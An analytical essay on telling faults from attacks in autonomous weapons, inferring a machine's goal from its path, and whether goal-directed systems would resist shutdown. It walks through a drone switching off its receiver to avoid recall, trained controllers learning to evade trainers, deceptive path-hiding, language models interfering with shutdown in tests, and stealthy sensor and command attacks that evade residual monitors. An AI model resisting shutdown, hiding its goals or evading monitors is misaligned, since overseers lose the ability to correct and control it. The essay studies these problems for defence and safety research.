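Everything so far assumes that nobody is interfering with the machine. In sensor spoofing, the sensor works properly but someone feeds it a false signal, such as an imitation satellite-navigation broadcast. In a cyber attack on the link or the software, someone blocks messages, inserts false ones or replays old ones.

These causes can closely resemble a fault. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025) describes an attack that disturbs a drone's gyroscope with sound, without any digital intrusion. It also explains that a healthy stabiliser acting on a false motion reading may overcompensate and shake the drone. An owner watching the telemetry could easily mistake the shaking for a broken motor.

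The drone's own checks may not show whether it is damaged. PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, compares each sensor reading with its prediction and ignores the reading if the two differ by more than a set limit. According to *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025), a long run of rejected readings indicates either spoofing or an abnormal sensor. The owner needs further evidence to tell which.

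*Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (2025) lists unusual changes in signal strength, unexpected frequencies and missing telemetry packets as signs of interference. A satellite-navigation signal that suddenly becomes strong may be fake, because genuine ones arrive very weak. If three drones in the same valley all report the same sideways jump in position, a false broadcast is much more likely than three simultaneous faults.

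Sensors can also be checked against one another, since they all measure the same moving machine. This works as long as most of them give correct readings. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) notes that under a severe attack it may be impossible to determine the machine's true state from its sensors. If two position sensors place a drone over a river and two others place it over a town, no one can tell from the readings alone which pair is wrong.

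Li, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems*, analyse mathematically how faults differ from attacks on the link. A fault changes how the machine responds to the commands it receives, while an attack on the link changes the commands sent to the machine, the measurements it sends back, or both. Faults and attacks show up in the same residual at the control station but affect different residuals on board, so an onboard monitor can separate them.

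The owner can compare the commands the station sent with the commands the machine received. A mismatch shows that something altered the messages in transit. The comparison works only if the machine's record reaches the owner in a form the intruder can't change, which again requires a cryptographic check.

### Attacks that stay under the threshold

An attacker who knows an alarm's threshold can try to stay below it. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) explains that residual tests respond well to a sudden jump in a sensor's readings but raise no alarm for a long time if the readings drift slowly. The drone's position estimate follows the false readings, so each new reading is close to the expected value. For example, a false signal that shifts the estimate by 10 centimetres every second would shift it by 60 metres in ten minutes.

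A higher threshold lets an attacker do more without setting off an alarm. *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (2018) makes this point about electricity networks, where operators who tolerate very few false alarms must set the threshold high. It also describes attacks that stop and start so that a cumulative sum never builds up. A weapon's owner faces the same trade-off, since the settings that made false alarms rare in the example above also let a 0.5σ shift go unnoticed for half an hour.

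One countermeasure is to check whether the residuals still look random. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) relies on ordinary noise falling on both sides of zero. An attacker who keeps pushing the residual in one direction leaves a pattern, even if no reading crosses the limit. A slowly failing sensor might leave the same pattern, so this test can detect a problem without identifying its cause.

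Li and colleagues prove that some attacks leave no trace in the control station's data. The attacker needs an exact model of the machine and the ability to alter both the commands and the returning measurements. Suppose the owner orders a turn of 5 degrees. The attacker changes it to 15 and subtracts the extra 10 from the heading the machine reports. The owner sees a 5-degree turn, and no threshold on the residual would expose the attack, because a healthy machine would produce the same residual.

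The proof assumes a perfect model and a linear system, in which doubling the command doubles the response. If damage has changed how the machine responds, the attacker's correction will no longer match and may become visible. The owner can also check the machine's data against an outside source, for instance by comparing the reported heading with a radar track.

Another defence, called watermarking, adds small secret variations to the commands and checks that the measurements respond to them. It works against an intruder who replays old telemetry, because the recording can't contain the current variations. It would not catch the altered turn above, because the machine still responds to the owner's variations and the attacker removes only the effect of the added 10 degrees from the measurements.

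### Acknowledgements and harmless test commands

When a weapon does not carry out an order, the owner first needs to know whether the order arrived. An acknowledgement, a message the machine sends back on receiving a command, can show this, but "received" may mean that the radio picked up the message, that the software accepted its security code, that the planner acted on it, or that the motors moved. A well-designed machine would report each of these separately.

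A weapon that doesn't acknowledge an order may still have received it. Suppose each message has an 80% chance of getting through in either direction, independently. An order then goes unacknowledged 36% of the time: 20% because the order never arrives, and 16% because the machine receives it but the reply is lost. So when the owner hears nothing, there is a 44% chance that the weapon has the order. Five attempts in a row would go unanswered only about 0.6% of the time on such a link, so that would suggest jamming, a broken radio or a machine that isn't answering.

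A machine can also acknowledge a command without obeying it. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026), a proposal for governing military AI agents, recommends that the owner send inconsequential commands during a mission and check that the machine carries them out promptly and correctly. A command might shift a secondary sensor slightly or briefly increase how often the machine reports on a minor channel.

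Test commands and acknowledgements can help operators distinguish a communication failure from a problem elsewhere in the weapon. If the weapon neither acknowledges nor carries out test commands, the trouble is probably in the link or the receiver. If it acknowledges and carries out test commands, and acknowledges a recall but flies on, the link is working and the problem is more likely a damaged part or the software.

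Sahoo sensibly wants the tests to be indistinguishable from routine commands, so that a machine cannot obey the tests while resisting the orders that matter. But a machine whose software puts the attack first could still pass every harmless test, because tilting a spare camera does not interfere with the attack, as a recall would.

These checks fail if the reporting software is compromised. An intruder who controls it can acknowledge an order the machine never followed and invent matching sensor readings. The owner then needs a test whose result doesn't pass through that software, such as ordering a small turn and looking for it on the owner's own radar, or reading the position of the weapon release through a separate circuit.

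### Measuring how far a machine obeys

Sahoo's proposal goes further and turns obedience into a number. The correction impact ratio compares how much a machine's behaviour changed after a correction with how much the operator intended it to change:

ratio = actual change / intended change

A ratio of 1 means the correction worked fully, and a ratio near 0 means the machine carried on as before. Before deployment, a machine would need a ratio of at least 0.9 for large corrections, such as an order to abort, and at least 0.6 for moderate ones.

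The ratio feeds into a control-quality score, which is the lowest of six scores between 0 and 1. They measure:

- whether the machine interprets instructions as the operator meant them
- the correction impact ratio, divided by a target value and capped at 1
- how closely the machine's beliefs agree with the operator's
- how much remains of a budget for irreversible actions
- how recently the machine and operator confirmed each other's picture of the situation
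- what share of a group of machines responds and behaves consistently with its orders

Above 0.8 the mission continues normally. Between 0.6 and 0.8 the operators watch more closely, and below 0.6 the machines may take only reversible actions. Below 0.4 each action needs explicit authorisation, and below 0.2 the machines go to a safe state. Software outside the machine's own planner enforces these limits, so the planner can't override them.

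Sahoo illustrates the score with an invented mission in which eight surveillance drones watch a river crossing. It is a worked scenario, not an experiment:

| Minute | Event | Correction impact ratio | Score for the ratio | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Mission starts | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 23 | An enemy feeds in false sensor data | Not stated | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 28 | One drone only partly obeys a correction | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
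| 33 | The commander resets that drone's beliefs | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 45 | The drones and commander synchronise | Not stated | Not stated | 0.86 |

At minute 28, the commander tells the drones to disregard a false target. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere. A commander who checked only for the acknowledgement would miss this.

The score at minute 28 is inconsistent with the others. A ratio of 0.40 gives a score of 0.67 only if the target is 0.6, but the scores at minutes 0 and 33 equal their ratios, which implies a target of 1. With a target of 0.6, both would have been capped at 1. If the target is 1 throughout, the score at minute 28 and the overall score should both be 0.40.

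The correction would leave the drones at the bottom edge of the same response level. The commander would also get no alert, because the alert for this measure sounds only below 0.6 and the score would be 0.67, even though the drone had failed the standard for a moderate correction. Sahoo's caption for the scenario puts this measure below its alert threshold at minute 28, which fits 0.40 but not 0.67.

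Two other figures look wrong. The group score stays at 1.0 at minute 28, but by Sahoo's definition it should be 0.875 because one drone in eight isn't following its orders. The irreversibility score is 0.71 at minute 33 and can rise only if someone refills the budget. The scenario mentions no refill, yet the overall score is 0.86 at minute 45, which requires an irreversibility score of at least 0.86. Without a refill, the overall score could not exceed 0.71, and the mission would not have returned to normal.

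These errors are easy to fix and don't undermine the basic idea. Taking the lowest score makes sense for a weapon because an average would hide a serious weakness. The six published scores at minute 28 average 0.78, which would have left the drones free to take irreversible actions. But one unreliable measurement can then restrict a healthy machine, and an enemy can exploit this. Sahoo calls this "denial-of-governance" and suggests keeping the thresholds secret and varying them. He also acknowledges that the measures still need calibrating against real systems.

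Damage and disobedience can also produce the same correction impact ratio. A drone that turns 20 degrees when ordered to turn 50 has a ratio of 0.4, whether a control surface has jammed or its planner is still steering it along the old course. To diagnose the fault, the owner has to read the ratio alongside the flight data. If the working control surfaces are at their limits, the drone is probably turning as hard as it can. If they have plenty of margin left and the residuals are normal, the cause is more likely to be in the software that decides where to go.

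## Inferring a machine's goal from its behaviour

If a weapon sends no trustworthy telemetry, the defender has to judge it by its movements. Its path can be good evidence that it is under control, but is much weaker evidence of its goal.

### The recalled drone

Consider again the armed drone that flies on after its crew orders it home. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose no intruder is involved. The drone may have damage that stops it from turning back, it may not have received the recall, or its software may have overridden the recall. Before looking at the path, the owner puts these at 60%, 35% and 5%. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

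The owner can update these probabilities with Bayes' rule. This means multiplying the probability of each explanation by how likely the drone's next action would be if that explanation were true, then dividing each result by the sum of all the results so that the probabilities add up to 1 again.

The drone first heads for its target. A drone with this kind of damage would do so 10% of the time, and a drone still on its mission 90% of the time. Multiplying these likelihoods by the prior probabilities of the three hypotheses gives 0.06, 0.315 and 0.045, which add up to 0.42. A gust then pushes the drone off course, and it steers back. A damaged drone would do this 5% of the time, and a drone under either of the other two hypotheses would do it 90% of the time.

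| Explanation | At the start | After it heads for the target | After it corrects for the gust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Recall not received | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Recall overridden | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

Two observations have almost ruled out damage, which was the most likely explanation at the start. The odds between the other two explanations are still 7 to 1, because both predict the same path. Another hour of watching would not change those odds, so the owner needs a different kind of evidence, such as an acknowledgement of the recall.

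The tie hardly matters to the force under attack, because either way there is a 99% chance that the drone is under control and still on its mission.

The accuracy of this answer depends on the likelihoods, though. The 5% assumes that a damaged drone can barely steer, but one with damage-tolerant control might correct for a gust as well as a healthy drone. If the figure were 50%, the final probability of damage would be about 8%.

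### Recognising a goal from a path

The owner of the recalled drone knew its target. An outside observer may have only a list of places the machine could be heading for. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, calculate a probability for each. They use ordinary planning software, which finds the cheapest way to reach a goal, and run it twice for every goal on the list. One run finds the cheapest plan that includes the actions the observer saw, and the other finds the cheapest plan that doesn't. If Δ is the first cost minus the second, the chance of seeing those actions from a machine with that goal is

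1 / (1 + e^(βΔ))

where β sets how strongly the observer expects the machine to prefer cheap routes. Bayes' rule then combines these chances with the prior probabilities.

In the main example, an agent walks across an 11 by 11 grid with six possible destinations, A to F. A straight step costs 1 and a diagonal step costs √2. After six steps, the observed path fits A badly, with a Δ of about 3.2, and C much better, with a Δ of about 0.8. If β is 1, the path is about seven and a half times as likely if the destination is C as it is if the destination is A.

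The walker was going to E by a roundabout route. The method first rated A, B and C most likely, then C and D, and settled on E only after step 11. An earlier version, from 2009, accepted a goal only if the actions fitted a perfectly efficient plan, so the detour would have ruled out all six destinations.

Slow inference is a problem when the machine is a weapon. In a test with 20 possible goals, the exact planner was given only a tenth of the actions. It always ranked the true goal among the most likely, but on average six goals tied for first place, and it took about 20 minutes. A faster planner took under a minute but missed the true goal every time. These times come from a 2010 computer. The faster planner did well on some other problems. In an intrusion-detection test with 15 goals, it matched the exact planner when given 30% of the actions and took about four seconds.

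The observer must supply a model of what the machine can do, the cost of each action, the starting situation, a list of possible goals and a prior probability for each goal. The model assumes that every action has its expected effect, which is false if a gust hits the machine or its rudder jams. Damage also changes the costs. A drone that can turn only left may take a long loop to reach a target on its right, and an observer using a model of the healthy drone would count the loop as evidence against that target.

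A worse problem is that if the true target isn't on the list of possible targets, the method divides all the probability among the wrong ones. It will also produce a likely destination for a drone that has no working steering and is drifting towards a town.

### Agent or device

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) tests whether it makes sense to attribute a goal to the machine at all, by comparing two descriptions of its movements. A "device" follows a rule that sets its next move based on what is in front of it and its last move. An "agent" has a goal and usually takes the best available step towards it. The test starts with even odds between the two descriptions, averages over many possible devices and agents, and uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each description is given the movements.

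They tried it on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which were the only possible goals. The odds below follow from their published likelihoods:

| Movement | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 100 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | 900 to 1 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Agent | 100,000 to 1 |
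| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The third row is encouraging because it suggests that a defender can still infer a machine's goal when the machine moves quite inefficiently. The random walk is the least certain case, since neither description predicts it well.

A machine that the test classifies as a "device" can still be dangerous. Orseau and colleagues discuss the thermostat, which is about as easy to describe by a rule (heat when the room is too cold) as by a goal (keep the room near the set temperature). The same is true of a homing missile that follows proportional navigation. One short formula predicts its path, so the test might well classify it as a device while it chases an aircraft.

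The test can also wrongly indicate that a system has no goal when its goal has changed. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The results strongly favoured the device description when the test assumed a single fixed goal, but strongly favoured the agent description once the researchers allowed for occasional changes of goal. A weapon that receives a new target mid-flight could therefore look broken to an observer who assumes its goal is fixed.

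Like goal recognition, the comparison depends on the observer's list of goals and map of the surroundings. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result is subjective. Two observers with different background knowledge can watch the same machine and reach different probabilities.

### Testing for consistent choices

Economists can test whether a shopper's choices serve a consistent goal without first listing the possible goals. They observe what the shopper buys as prices change and check whether any fixed set of preferences could explain all the purchases. In *Identifying Cognitive Radars*, Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues (2019) apply this test to an enemy radar that may be adjusting itself to get the best results from limited resources.

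In one version, the defender flies several drones past the radar, each carrying a detector that estimates how much of the radar's time the drone gets. The "price" of spending time on a drone is how precisely the radar can already predict its position. The defender changes the prices by manoeuvring the drones, because moving unpredictably lowers a drone's price.

Suppose there are two drones, A and B, and the radar has a budget of 10 (the numbers are invented). The table shows how two different radars divide their attention:

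| Round | Prices of A and B | Radar 1 gives A and B | Radar 2 gives A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 2 and 4 | 4 and 3 |
| 2 | 2 and 1 | 4 and 2 | 3 and 4 |

Each choice uses exactly the limit of 10. In round 1, Radar 1 chose "2 and 4" when "4 and 2" would have used only 8, so it must prefer "2 and 4". In round 2, "2 and 4" would have used only 8, but it chose "4 and 2". No fixed set of preferences can rank each above the other, so Radar 1 is not optimising. Radar 2 passes the test because in each round its other choice would have used 11, which is over the limit.

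Afriat's theorem extends this to any number of rounds and drones. Some set of preferences explains all the choices if and only if the choices never form a contradictory loop. The theorem assumes that more of anything is always better and that the preferences stay the same throughout.

Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, notes that any choices pass the test if there is only one quantity to choose. Any choices also pass if the defender raises or lowers all the prices by the same proportion, since no two choices can then contradict each other. Even when a pass is useful, many different preferences could explain the choices, and the test cannot show whether the radar is guiding a missile or just keeping watch.

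Measurement errors cause the opposite problem, because they can make consistent behaviour look contradictory. Krishnamurthy and colleagues limit the chance of wrongly concluding that an optimising radar isn't optimising, then choose the manoeuvres that best reveal one that isn't. Their test handles errors in either the radar's observed response or the defender's manoeuvres, but they could not analyse both together, and a real encounter would probably involve both.

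To use this test on a weapon, the defender would have to offer it many choices, perhaps between decoys at different distances. That might work over several hours on a patrolling drone, but not on a one-way attack drone, which chooses only once.

### Why behaviour alone is not enough

All three tests depend on an assumption about how competently the machine pursues its goal. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide the cause of behaviour into a goal and a "planner", which is everything that turns the goal into action, including any defects. Their first result is that without an assumption about the planner, any goal can explain any behaviour, because some planner would produce that behaviour from that goal.

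Suppose a drone flies steadily away from its base and towards a bridge. It may be trying to reach the bridge and working perfectly. It may be trying to return to base, with a fault that reverses every decision it makes. Or it may have no goal and be following a list of movements that happens to produce this path. The details of each explanation can be filled in so that it predicts every turn.

This ambiguity remains even if the observer knows exactly what the machine would do in every situation, as the proof assumes. So although observing the machine in more situations reduces ordinary ambiguity about its goals, it doesn't reduce this kind.

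The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the goal and the planner together, and find that this doesn't help for two reasons:

- Some absurd explanations are among the shortest. One has a planner that ignores its goal and always produces the observed behaviour. Another has a goal that consists of doing exactly what the machine did at each moment.
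- Reversing both the goal and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds very little to the program. In the drone's case, it takes little more than two minus signs.

These results hold for programming languages that can express such simple operations briefly, as ordinary ones can. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation of a person's behaviour is longer than the absurd ones, because human biases are complicated. They call that argument mostly qualitative, and it may not apply to a machine whose defects are simple.

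### What an owner knows about the machine

Armstrong and Mindermann were writing about people, whose minds nobody designed. They hope that a few assumptions about the goal and the planner would be enough for the inference to work. A weapon's owner can often get such assumptions from its hardware and design documents. If the software is known and a pre-flight check showed the rudder moving the correct way, the reversed-decision explanation would require a new fault that reversed everything and broke nothing else, which is possible but very unlikely.

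Experiments on the machine also help if they change its internal parts. Moving an obstacle only produces more behaviour, which the proof already accounts for. Replacing the steering unit with one known to work changes the planner but not the goal. If the drone then flies home, the old unit was probably at fault. If it flies to the bridge again, the owner should suspect the goal or the software that interprets it.

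This reply works well for a conventional autopilot, whose code contains a destination that an engineer can read. It is weaker for a hostile weapon that comes without documents, and for a damaged one that no longer matches its documents. It is also weaker for a controller that learned by trial and error, because the documents describe what the developers rewarded, and the controller may have learned something else.

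### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, in which a program remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. They trained a program to play a simple video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the character still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

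Other games produced the same kind of failure:

- A program that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else.
- A program rewarded for reaching a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had mostly learned the colour.
- A program rewarded for opening chests had trained where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, though it needed only half.

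A weapon could fail in the same way. If every enemy lorry in its training simulations were on a road, it might learn to attack lorries on roads, and further tests in the same simulations would not reveal the mistake.

Langosco and colleagues used Orseau and colleagues' comparison to separate a wrong goal from lost competence. The comparison gave a 0.9999 probability of being an agent to a program that reliably went to the goal's old location, but only 0.07 to one that had memorised a single route and got stuck when it started from somewhere else. This is close to what a defender needs, but it worked in a small grid where every open square was a possible goal. Langosco and colleagues warn that in larger settings sensible priors are hard to choose and the calculation soon becomes impractical.

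Looking inside the program can also mislead. The coin-game program had one part that chose moves and another that estimated how well the game was going. The estimates were highest just in front of the wall at the end of the level, which suggests that the goal was to reach the wall. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the character ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, so the part that chose moves had learned to go right.

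More varied training helps, and placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes training that minimises a program's largest expected shortfall from the best possible score in any situation. Standard training maximises the average score, so a program can do well while failing in rare situations. In theory the new objective prevents goal misgeneralisation, and in grid worlds it was more robust than standard training with randomised settings. However, the training methods didn't always find a program that achieved the new objective.

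### Measuring goal-directedness

Researchers have recently tried to measure how strongly a system pursues a goal, mostly by studying language models. The main difficulty is telling whether a system fails at a task because it can't do it or because it isn't trying to, and the same difficulty arises with damaged weapons.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a system's performance with the best it could achieve using its actual abilities. A score of 0 means the system did no better than chance, and 1 means it made full use of those abilities. For example, a system that measures blocks badly will not build the tallest tower, but it can still score 1.

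Suppose a damaged drone reaches its target in 50% of trials, while random flight would reach it in 10% (the figures are invented). If the best possible result with that damage is 60%, the drone has gained 40 of the possible 50 percentage points over random flight, a score of 0.8. An observer who used the healthy drone's best result of 90% instead would calculate a score of 0.5 and underestimate how strongly the damaged drone was still pursuing the target.

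*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) first tests what an agent can do, then rearranges a grid in ways that leave the task equally hard, so any fall in performance cannot be due to a harder task. It also examines the model's internal representations. A weapon's owner could examine its software this way, but an enemy usually could not.

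*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from a system's behaviour or from its internal workings. That may be right, but a defender only needs to predict where the weapon will go next, and a description that depends on the observer can still predict this well.

### Which observations tell a defender most

The most useful observations are those that different kinds of machine would respond to differently. The table shows how four undeceptive machines would typically behave:

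| Machine | Corrects after a gust | Goes round an obstacle and heads for the same place | Follows the target when it moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot steer | No | No | No |
| Holds a compass heading | Yes | No | No |
| Flies to a stored position | Yes | Yes | No |
| Homes on an object | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The best test is to move the target and see whether the machine follows. If it does, very little except pursuit could explain it. If it doesn't, the defender learns much less, because the machine may be flying to a stored position and will still hit whatever is there. A deceptive machine could also delay its turn until the last moment or follow a decoy for a while. A machine that weaves at random can hide a small turn, so the target has to move far enough that following it would take the machine well outside its usual weave.

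**A blocked route** comes next. A machine may avoid an obstacle by simple reflex, so the evidence lies in where it goes afterwards. It can hide its target by travelling only slightly farther. Suppose two possible targets lie 10 kilometres ahead of a drone and 4 kilometres apart. Flying straight to either one takes 10.2 kilometres. Flying down the middle for 7 kilometres and then turning towards one takes 10.6, about 4% more. The two targets remain equally likely until the drone turns, and at 30 metres per second the defender then has only two minutes. Random detours can also mislead, as the walker on its way to E showed.

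**Repeated choices** take longer to observe but are the best way to find out what attracts the machine. Langosco and colleagues based their 89% figure on 102 trials of the yellow gem against the red line. Random choices create contradictions that make a machine look as if it has no consistent goal. Krishnamurthy describes how a radar can deliberately hide what it is optimising by altering its responses so that they only just pass Afriat's test, while giving up as little performance as possible. An observer can then have little confidence in any estimate of the radar's preferences. According to Krishnamurthy, small sacrifices in performance can hide them to a significant extent.

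**A response to a disturbance** is the easiest evidence to get, because wind can provide the disturbance, but it is also the least informative. It mainly shows that the machine can steer. In principle, a machine flying to a position re-aims after a gust, while one holding a heading continues on a parallel line. But if the gust moves it 200 metres sideways, the change of direction is only about 1 degree when the target is 10 kilometres away. The change grows to 11 degrees at 1 kilometre, when the defender has little time to act on it. A few degrees of random weaving would hide the smaller correction, and a deceptive machine could wait before correcting.

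Designers can program this deception in advance, so the machine needs no intentions of its own. The simplest kind is to stop moving. The defender then has no path to analyse and must use other evidence to decide whether to attack the machine again.

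## Whether a goal-directed system would accept shutdown

An owner who orders a weapon to stop often relies on the weapon's own software to carry out the order. The software may fail because a programmer gave another instruction higher priority. A system that can plan might also work out that being shut down would keep it from its goal, and act to prevent it.

### The argument for resistance

Researchers have made this argument in various forms since at least 2008. Spelled out in full, it has six steps:

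1. The system compares plans by how well it expects each one to achieve its goal.
2. Its model of the world includes the possibility that its owner will stop it.
3. It expects to achieve less of its goal if that happens.
4. It can do something that makes a stop less likely.
5. Doing so costs less, measured by the goal, than the stop would.
6. Nothing else in the goal counts against doing so.

If all six hold, the plan that the system ranks highest will include preventing the stop.

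Suppose a drone scores 100 points for destroying a missile launcher and nothing otherwise (the numbers are invented). There is a 25% chance that its owner will stop it by radio first, and an 80% chance that it will succeed if it keeps running. If it leaves its radio receiver on, its expected score is 0.75 × 0.8 × 100 = 60. Switching the receiver off takes a little time, which lowers its chance of success to 76%, but nobody can then stop it by radio, so its expected score is 76. A drone that maximised its expected score would switch the receiver off.

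The sixth step is easy to overlook. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that something can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. This is a good objection to sweeping claims about AI, but it is weaker for a weapon whose objective counts only destroyed targets, because the weapon has no other value to restrain it.

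### Which machines meet the conditions

The ability to plan is not enough by itself to make a system resist shutdown. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, plans its moves, but Thornley (2024) notes in *The shutdown problem* that it has no information that people could shut it down and no way to stop them.

Most weapons with fixed programs are like MuZero in this respect. A route planner may compare thousands of paths, but it doesn't take the stop command into account. The main exception is a weapon programmed to evade interceptors, which has a crude model of one way it could be stopped and a means of avoiding it. Unless the weapon can tell its owner's fighters from the enemy's, it will evade both, making it harder for its owner to shoot down.

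A controller that learned by trial and error may avoid shutdown without having any model of it. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of shutdown, cites a 2016 paper in which Orseau and Armstrong warned that a learner might respond to interruptions by learning to disable its stop button. Suppose trainers halt a simulated drone whenever they see it near a village, and a halted run scores nothing. Training will then favour any habit that leads to fewer halts, such as keeping away from villages or flying where the trainers can't see the drone.

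A language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, can plan a mission step by step if developers connect it to a weapon. It can easily meet the first two conditions, because its training text describes operators and off-switches. Whether it meets the fourth depends on what its owner lets it control. It can switch off a receiver if it can issue any command on board, but not if it can only suggest routes. Some language models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests, but Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that this evidence is too limited to show what future systems would do when the stakes were catastrophic.

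### Two claims about weapons

Some papers addressed to the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons say that these weapons may resist being stopped. The talks take place under the same convention as the landmine protocol described earlier. In *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Colijn and Podar (2025) argue that a draft text from the talks wrongly assumes operators can always intervene. They state without qualification in their summary table that AI resists shutdown, but in the body of the paper they write that weapons may do so "under specific conditions".

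There is little evidence for even the careful version of this claim. Colijn and Podar give a hypothetical example in which commanders recall a unit after the fighting dies down, and the unit carries on because the recall contradicts its objective to "defend at all costs". Their only source is a 2015 paper on idealised agents, and they cite no incident or test of a weapon. None of the real losses of control described earlier is known to be such a case. A badly ordered list of priorities could also produce their scenario in a machine that has no model of shutdown. The claim is a reasonable warning about weapons with capable planners, but it has not been shown to be true of weapons in service.

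The other claim, that a simulated drone killed its operator, came from a thought experiment. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then head of AI test and operations for the US Air Force, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In his account, the drone killed its operator when the operator refused permission for some attacks. Once trained not to do that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders. Many news outlets reported this as a real simulation. The Air Force denied having run one, and Hamilton then told the Royal Aeronautical Society, which had hosted the conference, that he had misspoken and was describing a thought experiment.

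The thought experiment also depends on the drone being allowed to attack when it receives no reply, a detail that most retellings left out. If the drone needs explicit approval before each attack, killing the operator would not help it. It would instead have a reason to forge the approval or force the operator to give it, and preventing that calls for different protection.

### Corrigibility and indifference

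A corrigible system is one that accepts correction or shutdown without resisting or manipulating the people who order it. The term comes from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, who set out four requirements. The system should:

- tolerate, and preferably help with, attempts to alter it or turn it off
- not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers
- tend to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button, or at least report that they have broken
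- preserve people's ability to correct it, even as it changes itself or creates other systems

One early idea for getting an AI to accept shutdown was utility indifference. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator guarding an AI. The threat may achieve little, because the AI can try to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong instead proposes making the AI indifferent to whether the explosion happens.

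A designer can remove a system's incentive to resist shutdown by giving it compensating points when it obeys a stop order. Suppose a drone scores 10 points if it finishes its mission and none if its owner stops it, and there is a 40% chance of a stop. Its expected score is 6 if it leaves the stop signal alone and 9 if it blocks the signal, assuming that blocking takes 1 point off its score. If the designer adds 10 points for obeying a stop, leaving the signal alone is worth 10 whether or not the order comes. Blocking the signal is still worth 9, so the drone leaves it alone.

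The method has a serious flaw, which is that the drone now plans as if the stop order will never come, because it does equally well either way. If powering down the receiver saved battery worth half a point, the drone would expect 10.5 points with the receiver off and 10 with it on, so it would turn the receiver off to save power, even with no aim of avoiding a stop. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online reference work on AI, says that a proper solution should make the system want to preserve the switch.

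Carey and Everitt (2023) list this failure and two others in *Human Control*. An indifferent system has no reason to make sure people give it the right instruction, and it may create other systems that don't obey. For example, a lead drone might hand its attack to smaller drones that have no receivers.

A later version, causal indifference, fixes part of this. The system plans for both a world where the stop order comes and one where it doesn't, and ignores its influence over which one occurs. If failing to stop carries a penalty of 5 points, the drone that saves half a point by turning off its receiver would lose 5 in the world where the order comes, so it keeps the receiver on. It also has a reason not to hand the attack to drones that can't be recalled. But it still has no reason to keep its owner properly informed. Carey and Everitt reviewed the field in 2023 and found no method that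 met all four of Soares and colleagues' requirements.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead gave the machine the goal of doing what a person wants, but left it unsure what that is. If the person decides to switch it off, that decision is useful evidence of what the person wants.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a game in which the machine moves first. It can act immediately, shut itself down, or defer to a person, who then either allows the action or switches the machine off. Shutting down has a value of zero. The person knows the value of the action, while the machine has only a probabilistic estimate of it.

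Suppose a weapon estimates a 60% chance that an attack is worth +10 to its owner and a 40% chance that it is worth −20, perhaps because the target might be an ambulance. (The figures are invented.) Acting immediately is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

An operator who is always right would allow a good attack and stop a bad one, so deferring to the operator has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, and the weapon does best by leaving its off-switch alone.

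Now suppose that the weapon is 99% sure the attack is good, and that the operator makes the wrong decision 20% of the time. Acting is worth 9.7. Deferring is worth

0.99 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.01 × 0.2 × (−20) = 7.88

so the weapon does better by ignoring the operator. Either change alone would not have been enough:

| Chance the attack is good | Operator's error rate | Act | Shut down | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
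| 60% | 0% | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| 60% | 20% | −2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 99% | 0% | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 20% | 9.7 | 0 | 7.88 |

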